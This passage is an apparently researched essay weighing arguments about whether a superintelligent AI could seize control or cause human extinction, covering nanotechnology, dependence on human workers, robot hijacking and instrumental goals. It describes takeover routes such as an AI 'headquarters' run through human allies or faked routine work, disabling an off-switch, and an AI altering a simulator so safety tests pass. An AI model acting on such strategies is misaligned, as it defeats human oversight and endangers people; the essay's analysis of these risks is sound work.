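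titotal discovered that almost everyone in the group was a theorist. The only experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurred images of its surface. Without a clear image, the team couldn't have told whether it had moved an atom or not. It switched to silicon, where it managed to operate a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration seems to have petered out in the early 2010s without placing any carbon atoms on diamond.

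At the current pace, titotal guessed, such factories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. Moriarty described the field as "a long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario. Enthusiasts have been wrong about the timing before. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that the technology would arrive by 2010.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that what mattered was whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years, not the pace of human research. He gave this roughly even odds, but only about 5% for a factory made of diamond-like material, and admitted that he had made the numbers up. titotal agreed that self-copying machines more impressive than bacteria are very probably possible in some material, but disagreed about speed. titotal thought a system working in secret would have to either rely on human laboratory staff, who work at human speed, or wait years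 for people to build an automated laboratory.

Kokotajlo answered that people would only need to do the manual work, and that superintelligences could have a specialised laboratory running within a year or two. But he was assuming a million superintelligences with "an obedient human nation of servants", which is far more than an internet connection, and he agreed that secrecy would make the job harder. Even if he is right, his answer doesn't support the version in which a superintelligence tricks one person into mixing the contents of a parcel.

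Yudkowsky said in the discussion that he now mostly talks about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knows how to build with diamond. Covalent bonds are the strong links that hold diamond together, but they occur in many other materials too. This makes the claim easier to defend, but a commenter called Muireall pointed out that it might mean giving up the reliability of very stiff parts, which are supposed to work the same way every time. With softer parts, each step succeeds only some of the time and the machine needs ways to repair and recycle itself, which makes it much more like an ordinary living cell.

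When critics of the LessWrong version, *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, objected that none of this settled the argument about AI risk, titotal replied that the post had only examined one proposed method. That is fair, and outsiders can't settle much more. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that looked into manufacturing with atomic precision, found little consensus about whether, how or when anyone could develop it. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* suggests that it would be more useful to pick one technology, state exactly what the AI can do and what equipment it has, and then estimate how long the work would take. Kokotajlo and titotal partly did this in a comment thread.

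### Can simulation replace the laboratory?

Much of the dispute would disappear if a superintelligence could run its experiments inside a computer. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that it could avoid all real tests. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they suggest that it could get from one order what would otherwise take many, or build something that would work whichever of its ten best guesses was right. *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down* adds that an approximate simulation can often replace an experiment, as long as the result doesn't depend on fine details of physics that are unknown or take too much computation.

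These are sensible replies, and good scientists already do some of what they describe. But simulation has a harder limit. Molecules obey quantum mechanics, and to describe *n* particles exactly, each with only two possible states, an ordinary computer needs up to 2ⁿ numbers. That is about 10¹⁵ numbers for 50 particles and about 10⁹⁰ for 300, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, has around 10,000 atoms. Practical simulations therefore use approximations, and the surest way to test an approximation in a new situation is to compare it with measurements.

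The diamond project ran into this problem. One of its papers simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface, and the better version of the tool failed four times out of five. A later paper claimed that the tool worked every time in a more advanced simulation. titotal found the second result hard to believe, but no one could check it because the experiment was too difficult.

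A defender can reply that exact answers are rarely necessary. AlphaFold doesn't solve the quantum equations, and an engineer can design a bridge without tracking its atoms. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* considers a similar objection, that engineers can send off the plans for a complex electronic device and get back one that works the first time. This is possible only because other people have already tested the components thoroughly and recorded how they behave. No such record exists for the parts of a nanofactory, and even a superintelligence would probably have to run some experiments to compile one.

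Chaos also limits prediction, because small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, an initial error *e* becomes *e* × 2ᵗ after *t* days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately then adds only about ten days of useful forecast, and measuring them a million times more accurately adds about 20. Thinking harder doesn't help much, because the forecaster lacks information about the current state of the world. This is why nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon three months from now, and a superintelligence with the same instruments probably couldn't either.

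Chaos is less of an obstacle to building things. The molecules in a beaker collide chaotically, but a chemist can predict how fast a reaction will go because the rate depends only on their average behavior. A designer can also choose mechanisms that correct their own errors, as a thermostat does. Chaos would mainly hurt plans that depend on predicting an exact event weeks in advance, such as a certain wind or a certain reaction from a crowd, and would do much less harm to plans that can be adjusted along the way.

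### From one to many

If a first machine did work, it could multiply quickly by copying itself. A machine weighing a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, would become a tonne of machines after 60 doublings. That would take two months at one doubling a day, or two and a half days at one an hour, the rate that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Drexler's work.

Nothing keeps doubling for long, because each generation needs as much material and energy as all the earlier ones combined. *Grey goo is unlikely*, a technical critique of self-copying machines, notes that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. The Nanofactory Collaboration's design needs electricity and cooling. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that machines made from the common elements in air might avoid such limits, but that version is the furthest from anything people have built.

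Living things already copy themselves, so the pandemic in the story of Sable requires no new kind of machinery. The failure of the diamond project is therefore no reason to worry less about biological weapons, where the obstacles are more ordinary: acquiring the skill and materials, and not getting caught. But a disease can't repair a power line or make a computer chip. For that, a system without self-copying machines would need ordinary factories and somebody to run them.

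## Could it do without the people who keep its machines running?

Every AI system runs on chips that wear out, in buildings that overheat without cooling, and on electricity from a grid that people repair after storms. If a superintelligence killed everyone, the power would presumably fail soon afterwards, and the superintelligence would stop running.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) quotes the writer Samuel Butler, who made a version of this objection in 1863. He suggested that "the machines will treat us kindly" because they would depend on us as we depend on the lower animals. The comparison suggests that a dependent system would have a reason to keep some people alive, but not necessarily to treat them well. People depend on chickens, which has kept chickens numerous but hasn't made most of their lives pleasant.

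### Could AI kill everyone at all?

RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, took up the question in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 study by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Michael Vermeer describes the study in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out, and then tried to disprove it. They examined only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, and left aside whether it would try.

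The RAND team looked at nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. The bar for extinction was very high, because even a catastrophe that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear weapons. They couldn't tell whether disease was a likely extinction risk but couldn't rule it out. They judged that heating the climate could in principle kill everyone, though it was unclear what AI would contribute. Vermeer concludes that each scenario would be "immensely challenging" to carry out, but that extinction is possible.

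The study found that an AI would need four things, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that do the damage
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers

The last of these states the old objection more exactly. A disaster on this scale would leave isolated groups of survivors, so the AI would have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse. By then, the RAND report says, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down", which would stop the AI before it had finished.

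### Ruling through the people who do the work

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) replies that someone seizing power seldom kills everyone in the territory. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. The Observatory argues that once an AI had control, it could take its time pursuing anything else it wanted, including human extinction, and could order people to help.

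The example leaves out the German army, which had already invaded. The Dutch surrendered to an enemy that could obviously do much more damage, while a system with only an internet connection would have to find its own way to threaten people. One reader also complained that the Observatory had unfairly changed the question, since RAND had deliberately considered only extinction. But the Observatory is right that control requires far fewer deaths than extinction.

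*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates extinction from permanent loss of control for the same reason. Anyone arguing that AI would cause extinction has to explain why people everywhere would fail to intervene, adapt or hide. People could survive a permanent loss of control and even prosper, so arguing for that outcome doesn't require the same explanation. It might begin without a disaster, if people handed over one decision after another until they had no realistic way to take them back.

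Dependence on human workers is therefore a much weaker safeguard against takeover than against extinction. Like a human dictator, a system that ruled through people would need power station crews to keep coming to work, and they could threaten to strike. It would have to keep them paid, frightened or unaware of whom they worked for, as human rulers have often managed to do.

### What self-sufficiency would demand

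In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR turned the objection into something people can forecast by defining a "completely self-sufficient AI population" as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. An AI that killed the last human before reaching this point would also destroy itself.

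To keep running, the AI systems would need robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. They could make some extra copies of themselves by writing more efficient software, but eventually they would need more hardware. With today's technology, robots would have to dig very pure quartz from specialised mines, turn it into silicon wafers and etch circuits onto the wafers with lithography machines, which print patterns using light. They would also need to build more data centres and power stations. To keep growing after that, the systems would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short, cope with pollution from their own industry and protect themselves from geomagnetic storms, solar disturbances that can damage power grids. Cotra thinks this would take science far beyond what people know.

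Cotra's milestone depends on what people let AI do as well as on what it can do. An AI might be able to run a power plant through robots, but if people were still doing that work when they died, it would have to build the robots before the power failed. She counts this as a strength of the milestone because it exposes disagreements about how quickly people will hand the work over. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as fast as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

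Indefinite growth is a demanding standard, and a system might get by with less. With enough spare parts and a few good robots, it could perhaps keep a small data centre running while it built the industries it lacked. It would then need to get a chip factory working before its existing chips wore out.

### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who expected a robot army to "get noticed and stopped", disagrees. In their 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he puts the chance at under 10% within twenty years. His median forecast is fifty years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

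Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world take longer to spread than people expect. Six years earlier, he had watched Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but he expects the company to need years more to build enough of them and get approval to run them.

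#### Hands and brains

Lee and Cotra disagree about what is wrong with today's humanoid robots. Lee thinks the bodies aren't good enough. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up something fragile with exactly the right force, which is much harder for a robot than dancing. Cotra suspects the main problem is the AI that controls them, as she thinks it was with self-driving cars.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) provides some evidence for her view. It describes a surgical robot that can peel a quail egg without damaging the membrane inside, as long as a human is operating it. So a machine can do very delicate work when a good enough mind controls it. But hospitals pay a great deal for surgical robots and have people to service them, so this example doesn't answer Lee's worries about cost.

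The AI models that control robots still need to improve. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory for the safety of physical AI, report that models trained on large collections of robot data fail at tasks they weren't trained on. One recent model, π0.5, does much better and can work in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms. Besides a language model, its makers used data from many different robots and labels that people wrote by hand.

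Lee concedes that perfect hands may not be necessary. If robots were cheap and reliable, people could redesign other machines for them, with "bigger knobs or something". Alt and colleagues say that warehouses and ports have already begun to change this way.

#### Making enough of them, and keeping them working

Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate from yearly growth in production once everyone agreed that the robot bodies were good enough. Lee answered that cost falls predictably with scale, but repair is a separate problem. A robot isn't worth having if a motor in its elbow grinds down after a week, whereas a human body can work for decades.

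Suppose that factories make 10,000 adequate robots in the first year, about what Cotra thinks the industry makes now, and that output doubles every year. The table gives a rough estimate of the year in which the number of working robots would reach each total if nobody could repair worn-out ones.

| Working robots needed | They never wear out | They last a year | They last a week |
|---|---|---|---|
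| 1 million | Year 7 | Year 8 | Year 14 |
| 10 million | Year 10 | Year 11 | Year 17 |
| 100 million | Year 14 | Year 15 | Year 20 |

Most robots in a fast-growing fleet are new, so a robot that lasts a year is nearly as good as one that lasts forever, but one that lasts only a week sets the process back by six or seven years. The number of robots needed matters about as much as how long they last. Cotra talks of millions, which on these assumptions could be built within her ten years if the robots are sturdy, while Lee talks of 100 million or a billion, which couldn't be built in that time even if they never broke. The calculation also starts from the day adequate robots exist, which Lee doesn't think is close, and nobody knows whether output could keep doubling for so long.

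Robots may not be the only way to replace the people who maintain a superintelligence's machines. Cotra thinks self-copying machinery of the kind Yudkowsky imagines could arrive first, which is one reason her forecast timeline is much shorter than Lee's.

#### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that no textbook contains. An AI that killed everyone would lose all of this knowledge except what it had already learned.

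Cotra replies that by then companies would have trained AI systems on much of it, because automating those jobs is profitable. A very capable system could also learn the rest through trial and error, even if it did the task badly at first. Lee doubts automation would be that profitable, because he expects the routine work in a chip factory to be automated already, so replacing the remaining staff might save their salaries without producing many more chips. The interviewer, Clara Collier, points out that a shortage of trained staff is a regular complaint when the United States tries to build such factories at home, which gives companies a reason to try automating the work.

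Alt and colleagues warn that people can also lose the practical understanding they would need to run a process themselves once it becomes automatic. If Cotra is right about the money, people would be forgetting how to keep the chip factories going while AI systems were learning to do it.

#### How many people would be enough?

Even an AI that needed people might not need skilled ones. Cotra suggests a weaker milestone, in which unskilled workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do with their hands. Lee thinks this could be possible in theory a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

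Cotra and Lee differ by a factor of thousands on how many human workers an AI population would need. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots and a few thousand people could sustain a reasonably large one. Lee expects something like tens of millions of people, because the jobs robots can't fully do are scattered across the world. Someone has to climb the telephone pole, crawl under the floor to connect a cable, or be at a particular mine in Chile when the machine there jams. A robot may do 99% of such a job, but a person still has to be there for the remaining 1%.

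Cotra guesses that AI needs tens of millions of people today. She would like someone to map the whole production chain and track how that number shrinks, because the danger changes with it. Nobody could secretly coerce ten million workers, but an AI might be able to coerce a few hundred, or they might even volunteer. The count should also include the people who feed, house and treat the workers, so it would be larger than the number of jobs at mines and power stations.

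Lee would conclude that he was wrong if the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, rose rapidly in the next few years. Cotra would lengthen her forecast for robots if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the same period.

### Protection that wears off

An AI's dependence on people could decline for years without anyone being sure when it ended. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people do odd jobs, and nobody can tell whether those people are replaceable. An AI might not know either, so it could overestimate its self-sufficiency, kill everyone and then fail.

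Lo and Zhao built a mathematical model of how AI's dependence on people might protect people. They treat AI systems as competing lineages whose members share weights and computers. Some members use part of their resources to help people, while others use everything to copy themselves. Because of what the members share, one fault can disable many at once, and people can then decide which to restore. If they restore the helpful ones, helping works like insurance, and lineages that include helpers do better in the long run.

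In the model, AI that can't restore itself at all never drives humans extinct. As the human population falls, fewer people are left to restore the AI, so the next fault shrinks the AI population and the harm it does. This protection weakens as AI learns to restore itself, and if AI can keep growing without people, humans can go extinct.

In the model, harm is a steady pressure that grows with the number of AI systems relative to people, much as an invasive species squeezes out a native one. No AI system in the model plans ahead and attacks once. The result therefore gives some confidence that a dependent AI population wouldn't gradually crowd people out of existence, but it is weak evidence about a deliberate attack.

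An AI might reduce its dependence on people without fighting anyone. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes a scenario in which machine-run industry on Mars, where robots don't need air or food, takes fewer and fewer supplies from Earth. The paper estimates that this would take several decades to a century even with much better robots, which is much slower than what most people in this debate hope for or fear.

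### The AI headquarters

Until a hostile AI system can maintain itself, its most urgent problem is that people can switch it off. Karnofsky argues in his Cold Takes post that AI systems would solve this by acquiring an "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers, do research and eventually build robots and weapons.

He suggests several ways of getting one. Human allies could rent the land and servers in their own names, so the authorities would have little reason to look. Alternatively, the systems could stay on their developer's computers and fake evidence of ordinary work while doing something else. If armies had already put AI in charge of drones, the systems might openly defend territory, or offer to help a government in exchange for protection.

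An AI headquarters might survive even if people discovered it. Karnofsky thinks it could become dangerous enough that people would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries. It could also be underground, or there could be several. People might know that some AI systems were gathering resources and behaving badly without knowing how serious the threat was.

The servers are the easy part of this plan, because a rented building full of computers looks like any other data centre. Lee's objection about permits, deliveries and talkative workers applies to the factories that come later. But a headquarters would import its computer chips, as a small country does. If people found out about it and didn't dare to bomb it, they could still refuse to sell it replacements. For a while, a headquarters would keep people from switching the AI systems off, but the systems would still depend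 on a world economy that people run.

### Robots that other people built

A system might not have to build its own robots if it could take over someone else's. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a separate RAND paper, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from hostile control. They count self-driving cars, drones, and machines in homes and warehouses as robots. The hostile party could be a foreign state, a criminal group or a misaligned AI that found a security flaw common to many robot models.

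The damage would depend on what the robots could do. A hijacked Roomba vacuum cleaner couldn't do much harm, but a humanoid robot that can open doors and use tools could do a lot. Vermeer and colleagues therefore want manufacturers to give a robot only the abilities its job requires. They suggest limiting speed and grip, keeping the most general AI out of the software that controls robots, and allowing updates only while a robot is parked and plugged into an approved charging station.

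Some of these safeguards conflict. Alt and colleagues point out that shutting down a fleet of robots could mean visiting many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection would make this quicker, but it would also give an attacker a way in. Vermeer and colleagues propose an encrypted channel that only authorised people can use. This is sensible, but it makes that channel the most valuable target for a hostile system.

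Simple, specialised robots would also prolong the dependence Lee describes, because a machine bolted to a factory floor still needs a person to bring it parts and fix it. But Vermeer and colleagues admit that nearly every restriction has an economic cost. General-purpose robots appeal to companies because they can do many kinds of work, which is also why they would be useful to an AI with no people left.

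### No body, at the start

Tegmark wrote that a misaligned superintelligence "needs no robotic body". Serious harm over a network may not require one at any stage. To take over, the system needs bodies, but they can be human ones as long as enough people keep working for it. To keep running after human extinction, it needs machines that can do everything those people did.

For the most extreme outcome, "no body needed" means only that the system could begin without one. That still matters because an internet connection might be how it gains physical capabilities, by renting a building, directing workers or sending an update to other people's robots. But each of these depends on what people have already built and connected. The same superintelligence would have far more to work with in a world of 100 million humanoid robots than in today's, where most of the machines it could take over can't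 do physical work such as climbing a telephone pole.

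## Why would a system that wishes nobody ill cause harm?

RAND's list of what an AI would need in order to kill everyone begins with the objective of doing so. That sounds like malevolence, but an objective can also be a means to something else. A system might want people gone because they could switch it off, or it might pay them no attention while it used up what they live on. Defenders of the competence claim usually argue for it in three steps:

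1. A very intelligent system could have almost any goal.
2. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and keep itself running.
3. If the goal leaves out something people value, the system has no reason to spare it.

### Almost any goal

Bostrom named the first step the "orthogonality thesis" in a 2012 article. The thesis is that intelligence and goals can vary independently, like the two axes of a graph, which are orthogonal (at right angles). Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to achieve any given goal.

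Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, bases the thesis on the philosopher David Hume's observation of a gap between how the world is and how it ought to be. He compares a future full of strange and mostly happy intelligences with one in which most matter has become paperclips. A mind that prefers the happy future must contain something that ranks that future higher. In principle, someone could build a nearly identical mind with the ranking reversed, and it would know just as much about happiness and paperclips.

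Chess programs show this on a small scale. A program looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. If a programmer reverses the scores, the program looks ahead just as well as before but picks moves that lead toward a loss.

The thesis is about which minds are possible, so it is little help in predicting which ones companies will build. Companies don't pick minds at random, and the training that makes a system capable might also tend to give it certain goals. The thesis rules out only the assumption that enough intelligence by itself would make a system kind.

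### The same means for different ends

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different final goals would share some of the same aims. For example, a system that only wants to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to avoid destruction if it predicts that there will be fewer paperclips without it. It also has a reason to acquire materials and energy, and to stop people from changing its goal, because a system with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. Bostrom called such shared aims "convergent".

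*Simplifying the environment* (Sotala, 2016) suggests adding another item to the list: making the world simpler and so easier to predict, and people are among the harder things in it to predict.

The goals in these arguments are often admirable. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) mentions AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's speculation that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, might use up the Earth to build computers. It also mentions a system trying to cure cancer that kidnaps people to experiment on. The paper answers the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do by comparing the superintelligence to a strong chess program. A weak player can't predict the program's next move but can be confident that the program will win.

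The argument is strongest for goals that are never finished. A system that has to keep a company's profits as high as possible could always use more power and more time, whereas one that only has to book a flight by this evening gains little from owning a power station or from existing next year.

The best-known sentence in this debate, from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, concerns the third step. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," he wrote, adding that people are made of atoms it could use for something else. The more immediate conflict would probably be over what people need to live. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) argues, under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice", that human survival takes scarce resources, and that if a system found a use for all the available energy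 that served its goals better than keeping people alive, people would be unlikely to survive.

### What happens to the things a goal omits

Russell warns that if a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values.

This happens because the variables usually compete for the same resources. Suppose a town has 100 units of land to divide between factories, *x*, and parks, *y*. Residents value the first few units of each most, so the true value of a split is √*x* + √*y*. The town asks an AI system to plan the land use but gives it a goal that counts only factories.

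| Factories / parks | Score the system receives | True value to the town |
|---|---|---|
| 20 / 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 50 / 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 90 / 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 99 / 1 | 99 | 10.9 |
| 100 / 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

If the town starts with 20 units of factories, the system helps the residents at first, and they might conclude that they gave it a sensible goal. After the even split, each further improvement in its score makes them worse off. The last unit does the most harm, because it adds about 0.05 to the value of the factories and destroys a park worth 1. A mediocre planner that stops at 90 units therefore does less damage than an excellent one that builds on all the parkland.

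A planner that hated parks would also end at 100 and 0, so anyone who saw only the finished town couldn't tell whether its planner had hated parks or never considered them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general version. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but physical limits force trade-offs between them. A robot is given a goal that includes only some of these attributes, and it keeps improving its score on that goal. They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above that level, the robot could reduce it slightly to increase one that the goal includes, so the world would not yet have settled.

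Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this may not be a bad outcome. In the town, losing every park costs about 29% of the best possible value. If the system were clever enough to double the usable land and built factories on all 200 units, the true value would be √200, or 14.1, the same as the even split of the original land. But if the residents valued √*x* × √*y* instead, the even split would be worth 50, the 90/10 split 30, and a town without parks nothing, however much land the system added. This second formula doesn't really fit parks, but it does fit food and breathable air, which people can't live without.

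A second theorem gives two conditions that together make the loss limitless. Roughly, any sufficiently extreme state of the world must be either impossible or terrible, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough for the harm to outweigh everything gained. The town doesn't meet the second condition, because its parkland can't fall below zero.

Small experiments suggest that skill can make the effects of a bad goal worse. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023), a paper about using legal standards to guide AI, quotes the finding of Pan and colleagues that more capable agents often scored higher on the stated goal and lower on the true one. Sometimes the true score dropped sharply once an agent's ability passed a threshold. A sharp drop is more worrying than a gradual one because it gives less warning.

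### Couldn't the designers include everything?

Designers could fix this by adding the parks to the goal, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that designers will routinely fail to write a perfect goal, for much the same reasons that people fail to write complete contracts. People make mistakes, can't foresee every situation, and can't easily measure some of the things they care about. Human contracts still work, partly because a court can fill the gaps later, but an AI system has no equivalent unless somebody builds one.

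In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) tried to calculate how much a designer would have to specify. They considered goals that score outcomes, such as curing cancer, rather than the actions that lead to them. People want to give AI systems such goals because a system might find a cure by a method nobody knows.

Marklund and colleagues compare two robots that know nothing about human wishes. One is untrained, so it moves randomly, falls over and lies there. The other is superintelligent and rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary goal. They call an outcome catastrophic if it is worse than some threshold between the outcomes the two robots would produce. Only the second robot is likely to cause a catastrophe, and they conclude that the risk comes from "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence".

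Their theorem gives a minimum for the information the designer must supply about people's true preferences if a perfect optimiser is to stay above the threshold:

bits needed ≥ *D* / *p*

Here *D* measures how far the threshold lies above what pursuing an arbitrary goal would achieve, and *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome to reach if it tried. A small *p* makes the designer's job harder, because most of the good outcomes the designer describes will turn out to be impossible, so the goal must also rank the alternatives correctly.

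Suppose the best outcome scores 1, the threshold is 0.5, and an arbitrary goal would achieve about 0.01. *D* is then about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is less than a typical phone photo. Marklund and colleagues think the real figures are vastly larger. They guess that describing one outcome for an AI that maintains a company's software might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives. The theorem shows which inputs determine the answer, but the alarming conclusion comes from their estimates of those inputs, which nobody has measured.

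The main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Real preferences aren't like that, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups whose members share the same value, and argue that the number could still be enormous. But they leave to future work the more realistic kinds of generalisation that a learning system depends on.

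In their example of a failure, an AI maintains the software of an electricity grid, and its goal rewards few outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading exceeds a limit, so the AI raises the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent AI could hardly do this, because engineers would reject its changes to the code.

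Both papers also suggest ways to avoid the problem. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, even a poorly informed goal can do some good if the designer limits the system's capabilities by the right amount. In the town, that means stopping near the even split. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a system would be safe if it could leave unchanged everything its goal doesn't mention, though they admit this is hard to build. They also consider having a person update the goal at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most at that moment. This works if the system doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and lets the person change its goal. Omohundro's argument gives a reason to doubt that a capable system would let its goal be changed.

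### A region the agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model to test whether an indifferent superintelligence would leave people alone. The model divides the universe into regions, and an agent gets some amount of utility from the state of each. The agent can take resources from one region and use them in another. It is indifferent to a region if it gets the same utility whatever happens there.

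"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" proves that an agent will always take something from a region it is indifferent to if two conditions hold. The agent must have a way to extract resources that eventually yields more than it uses, as solar panels do with energy, and those resources must let it achieve more elsewhere than it could without them. A further theorem shows that an agent that cares a little about the region will still take the resources if it gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose by neglecting the region, so caring slightly about the people there may not be enough to protect them.

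"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" uses a toy world made of 0s and 1s to illustrate how an agent can harm people without wishing them ill. The agent can burn a digit, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Suppose the agent wants as many 1s as possible in its own region, which reads 0000, while people live in a region that reads 1010 and like it that way. The agent burns all four of the people's digits, leaving them with XXXX, and uses the energy to turn its own region into 1111.

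Even if the agent cares somewhat about the people's region, it may not preserve what they value there. If it wants 1s there too, it will burn nearly every 0 or turn it into a 1, and the 1010 pattern will still disappear. To protect that pattern, the agent would have to care about it in particular.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an indifferent system could use resources both on Earth and in space, in reply to some critics who expect it to go into space because there is far more energy there. Every square metre of land on Earth receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, about 3 kilowatt-hours, so a critic would have to show that the system would lose more than it gained by taking this energy. That is a fair demand, but people can increase the system's losses by fighting back. Whether the Earth is worth taking therefore depends partly on how much stronger the system is than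 people are.

Others argue that cooperation is also a convergent goal because trade makes both sides richer. In the model, agents trade only as long as it brings them more than taking the resources by force. This offers people some safety while AI systems depend on human labour, and much less once the systems can maintain themselves.

The model's agent is practically omniscient and stands outside the world it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems show what such an agent would have an incentive to do, but don't prove that every powerful AI system is dangerous.

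### Are people projecting their own drives?

*Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's 2015 complaint that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Pinker asked why AI shouldn't develop "along female lines" instead, able to solve problems but with no desire to kill innocent people or dominate civilisation.

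In the same passage, Pinker wrote that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself", which is very close to the orthogonality thesis. He and Bostrom agree that intelligence doesn't produce a lust for power, but they disagree about whether a system without that lust would still seek power because it is useful.

Torres was replying to Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of Skeptic magazine, who had cited Pinker and also argued that a machine without feelings can't want anything. Torres answered with the example of a runaway bulldozer, which illustrates the same point as Tegmark's missile. It is a weak answer to Pinker, because a bulldozer doesn't try to seize control or stop anyone from switching it off. Answering him requires the argument about instrumental goals.

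Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has similarly argued that the drive to dominate comes from evolution in social species, and that engineers have no reason to build it into machines. In a 2019 exchange with him, Russell described a robot whose only reward is for fetching coffee. There is a 1% chance that a person will switch it off on the way, but it can press a button that disables the person first. Pressing the button raises its chance of success from 99% to 100%, so that is its best plan, even though nobody programmed it to dominate anyone or to value its own survival.

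LeCun replied that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. The example partly supports him, because the robot would leave the button alone if its goal also included a penalty for disabling people that was larger than 1% of the reward for the coffee. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually fix a failure once they know about it, but think there are too many possible failures to list in advance. So LeCun and his critics disagree mainly about how many failures engineers would find in time, which depends on how the systems behave in practice and how much harm an early failure does.

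In 2016, Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which premise of the argument he denied. Caplan accepted that AI systems aren't automatically nice and could hurt people without hating them, but he rejected the premise that AI could plausibly become far more capable very quickly. He also thought "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, since no species or group of people is automatically nice either. He found dangerously unpleasant AI systems plausible only because governments would build them on purpose, and he considered this no scarier than the unpleasant governments that already exist.

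A reader named John pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with what Caplan had already accepted. If systems can hurt people without hating them, an engineer could make a dangerous one by accident. Another reader argued that people are nice to one another largely because they need each other, and that a superintelligence might not need anyone.

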